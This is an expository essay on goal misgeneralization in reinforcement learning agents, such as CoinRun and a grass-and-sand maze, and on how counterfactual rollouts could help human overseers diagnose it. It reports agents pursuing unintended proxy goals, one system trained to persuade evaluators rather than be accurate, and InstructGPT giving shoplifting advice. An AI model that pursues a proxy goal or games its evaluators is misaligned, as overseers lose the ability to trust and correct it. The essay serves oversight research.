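# Choosing Counterfactual Rollouts to Help Overseers Diagnose Goal Misgeneralization

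## What goal misgeneralization is and why training behaviour cannot reveal it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error at collecting reward, a number that the designers' code gives for some events and not for others. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. A rollout is a recorded run of the agent acting from some starting situation, and an overseer is a person who must use evidence such as rollouts to judge what goal the agent is pursuing. Here, an agent pursues a goal if its actions amount to a competent attempt at it, whether or not anything inside the agent represents that goal.

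An overseer who has watched an agent succeed a thousand times can still be wrong about its goal. The overseer can change the situation and watch again. Choosing what to change is the hard part, because a poor choice can make the overseer more confident in the wrong answer.

### CoinRun

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, of 10, for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. Once the agent had become good at this, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged and jumped capably,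 but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with an invisible coin as a control. The agent's score hardly changed, which suggests that it collected coins only when it happened to run into them. The original agent may have responded to the coin somewhat, since Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored it would have. Either way, most of the agent's behaviour was guided by a learned proxy, which is an unintended goal or feature that the agent follows and that coincided with the intended goal in training.

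### Wrong goal, lost skill or wrong reward

An agent can also do badly in a new situation because its skills fail there, which is called capability failure. Shah and colleagues show how this differs from goal misgeneralization with two tests of an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it showed capability failure, getting stuck near the edge of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization. It skilfully followed that bot from penalty to penalty, even though it could observe its own past rewards.

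Langosco and colleagues quantified the distinction by comparing two explanations of a rollout: that it came from an agent pursuing some goal, or that it came from a "device", a table of reactions with no goal. On their definition, a policy misgeneralizes if it earns low reward in the new environment while the goal-seeking explanation fits its rollouts better on average. In a small grid world, where they could compute both probabilities, they found a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. They concede that the method does not scale, because the calculations become intractable in large environments.

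Shah and colleagues added a further condition that the agent must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do so. They call this account of capability provisional. It is hard to apply by watching a rollout, because the overseer sees what the agent does and has to guess what it could have done.

A wrongly specified reward is another separate problem, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent does it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of human feedback that made AI systems better at convincing evaluators without making their answers more accurate, and it uses the coin experiment as its example of misgeneralization. In CoinRun the reward was correct. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the feedback was underspecified, not incorrect. Langosco and colleagues offer a practical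 test based on the agent's score on the reward it was given, which is high if the agent is exploiting a bad reward and low if it is misgeneralizing.

The test needs a trustworthy record of what the training rewarded, and sometimes nobody has one. Shah and colleagues considered InstructGPT, an early language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting despite training meant to make it harmless. They left open whether the model had seen few harmful questions and learned to be informative whatever the question, or whether the people rating its answers had preferred the informative ones.

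### Why more training rollouts do not help

Suppose an overseer holds two hypotheses about the CoinRun agent, "get the coin" and "move right". Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after some rollouts:

P(coin | rollouts) / P(right | rollouts) = [P(rollouts | coin) / P(rollouts | right)] × [P(coin) / P(right)]

The first factor on the right-hand side measures the diagnostic value of the rollouts, or how far they should shift belief between the candidate goals. In the training levels, both goals lead to the same place by the same route, so each rollout is equally probable under both hypotheses and the factor is 1. Even after ten thousand successful rollouts, the overseer's odds should be the same as at the start, although seeing so many successes may well make the overseer feel more confident.

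More than two goals usually fit an agent's training behaviour. A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, lists several for Monster Gridworld, a game from Shah and colleagues in which an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. "Collect shields and apples", "collect shields while monsters exist, and collect apples" and "collect exactly five shields, then apples" might all do about equally well in short training episodes, where monsters are nearly always present. These goals lead to different behaviour once the monsters are dead.

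The problem also arises outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that learns to label code as correct or faulty from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. Labelling the code correctly and predicting what the engineer would say are both optimal in training. They differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find. This case is hard for an overseer because the engineer cannot reliably label the code that would distinguish the two goals.

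If the rollouts cannot change the odds, the overseer might still improve the starting odds by knowing which goals training tends to produce. Langosco and colleagues expected proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because proxies use simpler features or because the agent meets them more often. The forum post contains a similar guess about simplicity. More recently, Brown and Young (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some on one goal and some on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, covering all 276 pairs of objects with 100 runs per pair.

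A simple score for each object predicted the agents' more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape generally influenced their choices more than colour did, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even where they were not useful in that stage. Brown and Young could also predict much of this from the training history alone.

That helps an overseer set the starting odds, but the overseer still needs to observe how the agent behaves. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Which feature an agent follows seems to depend on details of the set-up, and an overseer who relied on a general preference for shape would have misjudged this one.

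### Situations that separate two goals

The overseer needs a distinguishing situation, one in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this precisely for game levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, for a chosen margin C, if at least one policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable intended reward by more than C.

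One of their environments is a maze in which a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese. When the cheese is in the top-left corner, the shortest way to the corner is also the shortest way to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing for the proxy "go to the corner". When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can usually satisfy the proxy perfectly by going to the corner and staying there until time runs out.

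These definitions were written to analyse training, but two of their features also matter for an overseer. First, the words "at least one policy" mean that a distinguishing level does not guarantee a revealing rollout, since a mouse heading for the corner may happen to run over the cheese on its way. Second, a level that distinguishes the intended goal from one proxy may not distinguish that proxy from another.

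Ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels, can produce a misgeneralizing policy when few levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Training against an adversary that picks the levels with the most regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) provably avoids this if the optimization comes close enough to ideal. In experiments, ordinary training misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix in two environments and 1% in a third. The regret-based methods usually avoided misgeneralization even when these levels were rarer.

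A low score on distinguishing levels could mean that a policy had misgeneralized or that it had lost its skills, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues took two more measurements. They checked that the policies still earned high reward on non-distinguishing levels, and they scored the policies on the distinguishing levels by the proxy, which they had never used as a reward in training. The proxy score rose where the intended score fell, which is good evidence of a competent agent with the wrong goal. This method worked cleanly because the researchers had built the proxy into the environment and knew what to score. In their third environment, where a mouse collects keys to open chests, they found the proxy hard to write down and counted the keys the mouse was carrying instead.

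### Counterfactual rollouts

An overseer who suspects that an agent is pursuing a proxy goal can look for a distinguishing situation by altering one already seen. A counterfactual rollout starts from a deliberately altered situation and is shown to reveal how the change affects the agent's behaviour. The original and counterfactual rollouts shown together are called a contrast pair. Three kinds of counterfactual rollout are in use.

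The most familiar is the altered environment: move the coin, or swap the expert bot for a bad guide, and let the agent play.

Another kind of counterfactual rollout changes the agent's starting state. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) paused a running agent at a random moment and had a separate exploring policy steer it to a state it would not normally visit. They then returned control to the agent and recorded what it did. They preferred this to placing the agent directly in a new state because it guarantees that the agent could reach that state.

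The last kind is the forced alternative action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) worked with agents that drive a car on a simulated highway. At a given moment, they made the agent take its second-best action instead of its best, let it follow its own policy for seven more steps, and overlaid the result on what it had actually done.

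None of these is quite a counterfactual in the strict causal sense. A strict counterfactual is what would have happened in one particular past run if one thing had been different and everything else, including chance events, had stayed the same. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) write every chance event in a run as a function of a single random seed, so fixing the seed makes the agent and environment together deterministic. A new seed gives a new run, while changing the state at one moment under the same seed gives a strict counterfactual, a branch that shares the original run's past and random draws. They distinguish this from an intervention, which sets some feature of the world to see what tends to happen across many runs.

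The CoinRun test was an intervention of that sort. It placed the moved coins in new levels with different layouts and enemies, so the results show what the agent tends to do when coins are in unusual places, not what it would have done in a run already recorded. An overseer can get closer to a counterfactual in the strict sense by moving the coin in a saved level and replaying it with the same seed.

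Altering the starting state is further from a controlled comparison, because the exploring policy changes the agent's position, its surroundings and the time elapsed together, and reaches the new state by a route the agent would not have taken. Forcing an action comes closest, because the two runs are identical until the switch. After that, the other cars may still behave differently by chance unless the simulator replays the same random draws. The agent has also just done something it would not have chosen, so part of what the viewer sees is the agent recovering from that action.

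### Naming the proxy

Moving the coin shows an overseer that the CoinRun agent is not pursuing the coin, but not what it is pursuing instead. "Move right", "reach the end of the level" and "go to the tall wall" all fit the agent running past the coin, since the wall stands at the right-hand end of those levels. Langosco and colleagues therefore built a level whose end wall the agent could pass through. An agent seeking the wall should stop there or come back to it. Theirs went through and carried on to the right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just beside the wall, so two components of the same trained system had learned different proxies.

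Naming the agent's goal correctly helps the overseer predict its behaviour and fix it. Someone who thinks the goal is to reach a wall will wrongly expect the agent to stop at walls. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralization, but a designer has to know to vary the coin's position. Varying its colour while leaving it at the right-hand end would presumably have achieved nothing. Déletang and colleagues studied an agent that chose its path through a maze by whether the floor was grass or sand. They warn that finding the responsible feature can be much harder than discovering that something is wrong.

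No overseer can watch every possible alteration, so someone or something needs a selection rule, a procedure for deciding which rollouts the overseer sees. Four rules have serious arguments behind them:

- Show the alternatives to an event that people imagine for themselves without prompting, known as spontaneous counterfactuals.
- Show situations in which the rival goals predict different behaviour.
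- Start from a model of what the overseer already believes and choose the rollouts that would correct it, as *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did with demonstrations by simulated robots.
- Let the agent's own behaviour pick the situations, for instance the moments at which it most strongly prefers one action to the others.

No published study appears to have compared such rules with human judges on agents known to misgeneralize. The closest is an experiment by Frost and colleagues, whose agent had learned to reach a goal from one room of a four-room grid and typically failed when it started in another. Online workers watched ten rollouts chosen in one of three ways: at random, by the agent's certainty about its next action, or from the altered starting states described above. They then saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and chose which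 of three videos showed what it did next.

Guessing would have given a score of 33.3%. In groups of ten, people who had seen random rollouts scored 4%, those who had seen the agent's most certain moments scored 14.6%, and those who had seen altered starting states scored 36.4%. Scoring as low as 4% takes a firm wrong belief. The people who had seen random rollouts had only seen the agent succeed, so they probably chose the false video in which it always succeeded. Frost and colleagues noticed informally that participants tended to assume an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

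The altered starts seem to have removed the false belief without replacing it with a true one, since 36.4% is barely better than guessing. On a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed from a given state, the groups scored 63%, 64% and 69%, with no significant difference. The study also does not show that the agent was pursuing another goal in the unfamiliar room, so this may have been a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization. Participants only had to predict the agent's behaviour, not name its goal.

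Other experiments come close to the missing study. Amitai and colleagues asked people to work out what their highway agents preferred, and tried several ways of selecting the moments to show, but they had trained those preferences in on purpose. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) also used agents with deliberately trained preferences, four of them, in Ms. Pacman. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) had non-experts look for a flawed Space Invaders agent with the help of altered game images, and compared two ways of producing the images. In *ACTER* (2024), non-experts rated counterfactual explanations of an agent's failure more highly than the alternative but diagnosed the failure no better. CoinRun would make a good subject for the missing study, since the permeable wall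 test has already shown which goal the agent learned.

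## The case for showing the alternatives people imagine for themselves

When something goes wrong, people readily imagine how it might have gone differently. For more than forty years, psychologists have studied which alternatives come to mind. One way to choose rollouts is to use this research to show overseers the alternatives they would have imagined on their own, called spontaneous counterfactuals.

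The idea comes from research on explaining AI decisions to users, not from work on goal misgeneralization. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another, and complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, made a narrower case. Some counterfactuals help people understand a system more than others do, and the ones people create for themselves are a guide to which. Applied to an overseer, the argument would run like this:

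1. People explain by contrast.
2. They consider only a few of the possible alternatives.
3. An explanation works when it addresses the alternative the listener has in mind.
4. Rollouts should therefore show the alternatives that overseers are likely to have in mind.

Miller's review supports much of this. People rarely ask simply why an event happened. They ask why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. Someone who asks why the CoinRun agent ran past the coin probably means "instead of jumping for it". An account of why it ran instead of standing still would be true and no help. People also don't expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two from a very long list, and their biases influence the choice. Finally, explaining is social, so a good explainer takes account of what the listener already believes. (The rule here relies on what people in general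 tend to imagine, not on a model of one particular overseer's beliefs.)

*Counterfactual Thinking* (De Brigard, 2025) describes two accounts of why people consider few alternatives. In the first, a person starts with two mental models, one of what happened and one of the alternative, and adds others only with more time. In the second, the person draws a small sample from the possible alternatives, favouring those that seem both likely and valuable, and reasons only about that sample.

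The argument still has a gap, because knowing which outcome the overseer has in mind does not settle which change to show. A foil is an outcome, such as the agent collecting the coin, while a counterfactual rollout begins from a changed situation. Many changes could produce the same foil, such as a lower coin, one fewer enemy, or a better-timed jump. A defender has to add that the changes people think of tend to reveal why the agent acted as it did.

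Miller's review cannot supply that step, because it concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, whereas an agent's goal is a general fact about what it does across many situations. Miller also observes that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for a person, but an overseer who wants to know what an agent is pursuing needs the most likely one.

### What people change

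*The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) proposed that people answer many questions about events by running something like a simulation in their heads. If the simulation reaches an outcome easily, they judge that the outcome could easily have happened. In one example, two travellers get stuck in the same traffic jam and reach the airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Both men had expected to miss their flights, and both did, but 96% of the students who read this said the second man would be more upset. It is easier to imagine him catching his flight, because he needed to make up only five minutes instead of thirty.

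To find out which changes come easily, Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story about a banker, Mr Jones, who dies on his way home from work. He brakes hard for an amber light that he could have driven through. When the light changes he starts to cross, and a drugged teenage boy drives a truck into his car. In one version Mr Jones had left work at the regular time but had taken an unusual route along the shore, to enjoy the view. In the other he had taken his regular route but had left early to do some chores. Roughly sixty students read each version and completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might have. These are the counts for the first thing each student changed:

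| What the student changed | Unusual route, regular time | Regular route, unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left | 2 | 16 |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The boy's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

Kahneman and Tversky called a change "downhill" if it removes something surprising and "uphill" if it introduces something unlikely. The students strongly preferred downhill changes, so they restored whichever of the two habits Mr Jones had broken. None of them made a "horizontal" change, which swaps one arbitrary value for another that is just as likely. For example, no student mentioned that Mr Jones would have lived if he had reached the crossing two or three seconds sooner.

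The students also tended to change whatever they were focusing on. In another version, the boy had a name, Tom, and had grabbed the car keys from a table during a quarrel with his father. Of the students who answered as Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, most often by keeping the keys off the table. Only 28% of those who answered as Mr Jones's relatives mentioned Tom at all.

Later work added more regularities. According to De Brigard's overview, people prefer to change events that someone could have controlled, events that came late in a sequence, and things people did rather than things they failed to do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Regretted Situations Involving Controllable Versus Uncontrollable Events* retells the classic story about control, in which a Mr Bianchi gets home too late to save his wife from a heart attack because he had an asthma attack, broke his glasses,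 and stopped at a bar for a beer. People most often imagined that he hadn't stopped for the beer. Byrne has also noted that people tend to add something to a situation more than they take something away, and that they imagine better outcomes more often than worse ones.

These regularities can conflict, and they depend on what people know about the reasons for an action. In research described by Dixon and Byrne (2011), people did not focus on Mr Jones's scenic route when they read that he took it to collect medicine for his sick wife. In other research, people imagined changing a habitual stop at a bar because the person who made it could control it. To predict what overseers will imagine, a designer would therefore need to know which of the agent's actions they consider exceptional, controllable or justified.

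The "If only..." prompt may also shape the results. Participants choose the content of the alternative, but the prompt asks them for one and invites one in which things go better. An overseer watching an agent has no such prompt. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, note that people think counterfactually without prompting, and do so more after bad or unexpected outcomes. A successful training rollout is neither bad nor unexpected, so an overseer who has watched only successes may imagine few alternatives of any kind, even though that overseer needs them most.

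### Players, readers and watchers

Most of these findings come from people reading short stories. In *Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers* (2007), Girotto and colleagues asked whether people who live through an event imagine the same alternatives as people who read about it. In their game, a player chooses between two envelopes, one holding an easy multiplication problem and the other a hard one, and then has 30 seconds to solve it. People who read about a player choosing the hard problem and failing tended to undo the choice ("if only she had picked the other envelope"), while people who played and failed in the same way tended to change the problem ("if only I had had more time"). The researchers found this pattern across eight studies and ruled out differences in motivation as an explanation. They attribute it to the different information available to players and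 readers.

An overseer watches rather than plays or reads. *Counterfactual thoughts by experienced, observed and narrated events* (Girotto, 2011) reports four further studies in which some participants watched someone else choose the harder task and fail. Like the players, these observers imagined other ways of solving the task, while readers imagined the person choosing the easier task. The suggested reason is that playing or watching engages attention more than reading does.

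This is a difficulty for a selection rule based on spontaneous counterfactuals. An overseer who watches a video of an agent's failure may imagine different alternatives from a colleague who reads a written report of it, so the rule would pick different rollouts for them even though the agent's goal is the same. The best evidence for the rule also comes from stories, but overseers are more like people who watch events, and there is much less evidence about them. De Brigard raises a similar doubt about whether results from stories apply to people's own lives, and adds that most participants have been young, Western-educated adults.

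### Normality and the choice of a cause

There is good reason to hope that the alternatives people imagine would lead them to causes, because how normal an event is affects both whether people imagine it going differently and whether they call it a cause. A house fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, but people name the spark, because the oxygen is there whether or not anything burns. In a laboratory that engineers keep free of oxygen, people would name the leak that let some in. A natural explanation is that people can easily imagine an unusual event not happening, and doing so shows them what difference it made. If people choose causes this way, the alternatives they imagine should point to the causes they would name.

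Gerstenberg and colleagues made the link between counterfactuals and causes precise in their counterfactual simulation model (2021), which covers judgments about physical events. Suppose that ball A hits ball B, and B then rolls through a gate. To judge whether A caused this, the viewer imagines the same scene without A, with some uncertainty about where B would have gone. In its basic form, the model predicts that agreement with "A caused it" rises with

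P(the outcome would have been different | what the viewer saw, with A removed)

If B was clearly heading for the wall beside the gate, this probability is high and A gets the credit. If B would have gone through anyway, the probability is low, even though A hit B.

The same calculation works very well for the CoinRun agent, where it means removing the coin and checking whether the agent would still have run to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues did something close to this with the real agent when they moved the coin, and the agent generally still ran to the end. But neither the model nor that experiment supports showing people the alternatives they think of first. The model predicts how strongly people will endorse a given candidate cause, but it does not establish that they will think of the right one.

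Overseers also face a difficulty that the billiard viewers do not. Most people have a fair idea of how a ball rolls, but to imagine what an agent would do without the coin, an overseer needs some idea of what goal the agent is pursuing, which is what the overseer is trying to find out. Someone who believes the agent is pursuing the coin will imagine it searching or stopping. Because that imagined behavior follows from the belief, only a real rollout can contradict the belief.

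### When people undo one thing and blame another

Mandel and Lehman (1996), in *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability*, compared people's counterfactual thoughts about an outcome with their thoughts about what caused it and what might have prevented it. For a car crash like Mr Jones's, people tended to name the drunk driver as the cause, but when they imagined the crash not happening, they tended to change the victim's unusual route home. Across three studies with such scenarios, counterfactual thoughts overlapped mainly with thoughts about prevention.

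Kahneman and Tversky had already noted how few students mentally undid the accident by removing the boy, even though most people would naturally see his behaviour as its cause.

Mandel and Spellman, in *When Possibility Informs Reality*, explain the difference by the purpose of each kind of thought. People think counterfactually to find ways to prevent bad or uncommon outcomes, and they think about causes to find whatever goes along with the outcome from case to case. Drunk driving goes along with crashes, and driving by the shore does not, although avoiding the shore would have saved this particular man. Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015), in *The effect of controllability and causality on counterfactual thinking*, similarly summarize earlier findings that people thinking about prevention tend to focus on events that someone could control, and on events that made an outcome possible more than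 on those that caused it.

This is the most direct evidence against the assumption the argument needs. An overseer looking for an agent's goal wants to know what the agent's behaviour correlates with across situations. If the counterfactuals the overseer spontaneously imagines are about prevention, they will tend to show how one failure could have gone better. Mandel and Spellman allow that imagining alternatives can change people's causal beliefs by changing how probable the alternatives seem, but the change can make those beliefs less accurate as well as more accurate.

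This evidence is also limited because it comes from readers of stories about human accidents, who already knew the facts and had no hidden goal to discover. People investigating a puzzling agent might ask different questions. An overseer might also reasonably think about how to prevent failures, but removing an enemy from one level to prevent one failure would leave the agent with the same goal.

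### Do people learn more from natural-seeming contrasts?

Two experiments on explaining AI systems come closer to the overseer's task. In one, people made their own counterfactuals for a classifier's mistakes. In the other, people learned from counterfactuals that a program had chosen.

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, trained a neural network to read handwritten digits and selected 50 of the 107 test images it mislabelled. They gave 42 computer science students these images and a simple drawing tool. The students saw how the network had mislabelled each image, such as a 5 labelled as a 3, and edited the image to help the network label it correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest changes needed. They then compared the students' edits with those of four standard algorithms for producing counterfactual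 images.

The students made much larger changes than three of the four algorithms, while the fourth algorithm's changes were about the same size as the students' or larger, depending on the measure. Asking for minimal edits made the students' changes smaller, but still larger than the machine-made ones. The students' images also looked more like typical examples of the correct digit. The network's average confidence that they showed the right digit was 0.94, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the algorithms' images. In a small pilot with doodles, five people corrected a helicopter that the network had mistaken for a mushroom. They added rotor blades, while the algorithms made barely visible changes to a few pixels. In both experiments, people drew more often than they erased.

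The comparison is less direct because the researchers averaged all the students' edits of an image before comparing them with each algorithm's single edit. Averaging cannot have exaggerated the size of the changes, since an average image is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average. But it may have made the human images look more typical than any one student's drawing was.

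These results show what people produce when they want to correct a mistake. A bold, complete 5 gets the right label, but it differs from the original in so many ways that nobody could tell from the pair which stroke caused the network's error, though Delaney and colleagues did not test this. The students' task was to help the program, which is closer to teaching than to diagnosis. A later workshop abstract of *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* proposes that people's and machines' explanations differ because they serve different goals.

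The study by Kuhl and colleagues did measure learning. Participants played an online game in which they fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grew or shrank depending on how good the diet was. The hidden rule was that growth depended on the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet also included one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. After every second round, players saw which diets would have worked better than the ones they chose.

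For one group the program suggested the closest counterfactual, which is the diet x′ that minimizes

ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · θ(x′, x)

Here x is the diet the player chose, h(x′) is the growth predicted for the new diet x′, and y′ is the target growth. The first term penalizes a diet whose predicted growth misses the target, the second penalizes distance from the player's own choice, and C sets the balance between them. The other group received "plausible" counterfactuals, for which the program solved the same problem but could suggest only diets from its training data, which often meant a bigger change.

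Among the 74 players whose data Kuhl and colleagues kept, the two groups did similarly for most of the game, but players given the closest suggestions had significantly larger packs than those given plausible ones in the last two of the twelve rounds. The researchers had expected the plausible suggestions to teach more, because they were representative of the training data. The two groups found the suggestions about equally useful.

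The more relevant result for diagnosis is how well players could say, after the game, which plants had mattered. On average, the closest group classified 2.85 of the five plants correctly and the plausible group 3.21, where guessing would give 2.5. Only the plausible group did significantly better than guessing, but the difference between the groups was not significant, so the study does not show that plausible suggestions were better for this purpose. Still, the players who fed the aliens best were no better at saying what the aliens needed. An overseer could likewise become good at improving an agent's results without learning what goal the agent is pursuing.

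A program chose both kinds of suggestion, so neither shows what players would have imagined for themselves. Kuhl and colleagues propose that small changes felt more natural to players, who had no idea what a normal alien diet looked like. That would fit theories on which the most plausible alternative is the one most similar to what happened. It fits less well with the students who redrew whole digits even when told to change as little as possible. Those students knew what a 5 should look like, and perhaps people stay close to what happened only when they don't know what a typical case looks like. If so, experts and beginners would naturally imagine different alternatives, and a selection rule would need to take the overseer's expertise into account.

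### What a CoinRun viewer might imagine

Nobody has asked people to complete "If only..." about a CoinRun agent, so what follows is an illustration of how these findings might apply.

Suppose a viewer watches a training level in which the agent mistimes its last jump and dies just short of the coin. The jump is a recent action by the agent and looks controllable. People who watched the envelope game, as this viewer watches the level, thought about other ways of solving the task. The viewer is therefore likely to think "if only it had jumped sooner". A rollout with a better jump would end with the agent touching the coin against the right-hand wall. "Get the coin" and "move right" both predict that ending, so the contrast pair doesn't help the viewer choose between them. It might still persuade the viewer that the agent's goal is the coin, because the agent appears to try to get it and succeeds.

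Moving the coin would separate the two goals, but the viewer has little reason to think of it. The coin has been by the wall in every level so far, so moving it is an uphill change, from the normal to the unusual. When Mr Jones had left work at his regular time, only 2 students imagined him leaving at a different time. A viewer who did not see the wall as the coin's normal place might think its position was arbitrary, and none of the students changed an arbitrary value.

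Spontaneous counterfactuals are more useful to a viewer who has already seen the agent run past a coin that wasn't in its usual place by the wall. To that viewer, the coin's new position is the exception, so imagining it back by the wall is a downhill change. The resulting contrast pair is informative because the agent runs to the right-hand end in both versions, even though the coin has moved. Spontaneous counterfactuals could therefore help people understand a distinguishing situation once somebody has found one, but they are much less likely to help people find it.

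### The defenders' reply

A defender can accept most of this and still argue that an overseer must understand a contrast to learn from it. The algorithms in the digit study changed their images as little as possible, and people could barely see some of the differences. Kuhl and colleagues warn that closest counterfactuals can resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to alter a model's output. They also suggest that large differences may overload people. A defender might add that Frost and colleagues' viewers, who saw an agent start from unfamiliar states, barely beat guessing when they predicted its behaviour in a new room. Perhaps they could not relate those states to anything they knew, although the experiment did not test this.

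The reply is reasonable, but it reduces the role of familiarity. Designers would choose which situations to show based on their diagnostic value, and use the psychology of imagination to help decide how to show them. In CoinRun, a designer could replay a run that the viewer had already seen, moving only the coin. The viewer would then see a familiar scene with one visible change, even though most viewers would not have thought of that change.

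That compromise works in CoinRun because the revealing change is easy to see. In other cases, the situation that best separates two goals may be unfamiliar in several ways at once, and a designer who insisted on familiar contrasts would leave it out. Whether the gain in comprehension is worth that loss depends on how much familiarity helps people diagnose the problem, which these experiments did not measure. Researchers could test this directly with Delaney and colleagues' images by showing new participants the original digits beside either the students' edits or the algorithms' edits and asking what had misled the network.

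## The case for situations in which rival goals predict different behaviour

A designer could choose rollouts solely by whether the candidate goals predict different behaviour in them, ignoring whether the situation looks natural or whether anyone would have imagined it. The designer would then show a strange level that distinguishes two goals rather than a realistic one in which every candidate goal leads to the same actions.

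Amin and Singh (2016) formalised this view in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, and usually many reward functions fit equally well. Amin and Singh identified two reasons for this. Some reward functions produce the same behaviour in every possible environment, as when one counts in dollars and the other in cents. No experiment can distinguish these, but there is no need to, because they are the same incentives in different units. Other reward functions, such as "get the coin" and "move right", produce the same behaviour only in the environment the observer happened to watch, and a different environment can distinguish them.

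Their example is an agent in a walled grid that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is slightly rewarding too, and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Rearranging the walls shows that y is rewarding. In a further layout, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows how the rewards of the two squares compare.

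Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can build any environment needs few experiments to find the reward of each of d states to within a margin ε (apart from the choice of units), since the number grows only with log(d/ε). An experimenter with a limited set of environments can instead use a greedy rule, always picking the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. With slightly more experiments, this rule does almost as well as the best possible plan. By contrast, in simulations where the best square had a reward of 10, even the best method that used a single environment misjudged some square's reward by more than 5.

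These results assume that the agent acts optimally for its reward. Trained agents make mistakes, so a real overseer has to work with probabilities and allow for lack of skill.

### The grass-and-sand maze

Déletang and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, built two agents that behave the same until someone makes a particular change to their maze. Each agent walks up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turns left or right. A reward pill lies at one end of the crossbar, and the floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where one floor went with a pill on the left and the other with a pill on the right. Agent B trained in all four combinations of floor and pill position. An analyst who doesn't know how the agents were trained has to work out whether each one is pursuing the pill.

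The analyst first watches the agents in mazes like those agent A trained in, then sets the pill's position independently of the floor, and finally sets the floor independently of the pill. These are the estimated probabilities, based on 1,000 rollouts:

| What the analyst does | Agent's choice | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches runs with the pill on the left | Left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
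| Watches runs with the pill on the right | Right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Puts the pill on the left | Left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Puts the pill on the right | Right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Lays the floor that went with left | Left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Lays the floor that went with right | Right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Both agents look almost perfect to an analyst who only watches. Once the pill moves independently of the floor, agent A finds it about half the time, as it would by chance, while agent B still finds it almost every time. The last two rows show that this is because agent A follows the floor and agent B ignores it.

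### Conditioning and intervening

The first two rows come from conditioning, which means selecting the runs in which the pill happened to be on the left and counting how often the agent went left. The next two come from intervening, which means putting the pill on the left whatever the floor is. The standard notation for an intervention is "do". Write T for the end the agent chooses, R for the position of the pill, F for the floor and l for left. Then:

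P(T = l | R = l) = Σ_f P(T = l | F = f, R = l) · P(F = f | R = l)

P(T = l | do(R = l)) = Σ_f P(T = l | F = f, R = l) · P(F = f)

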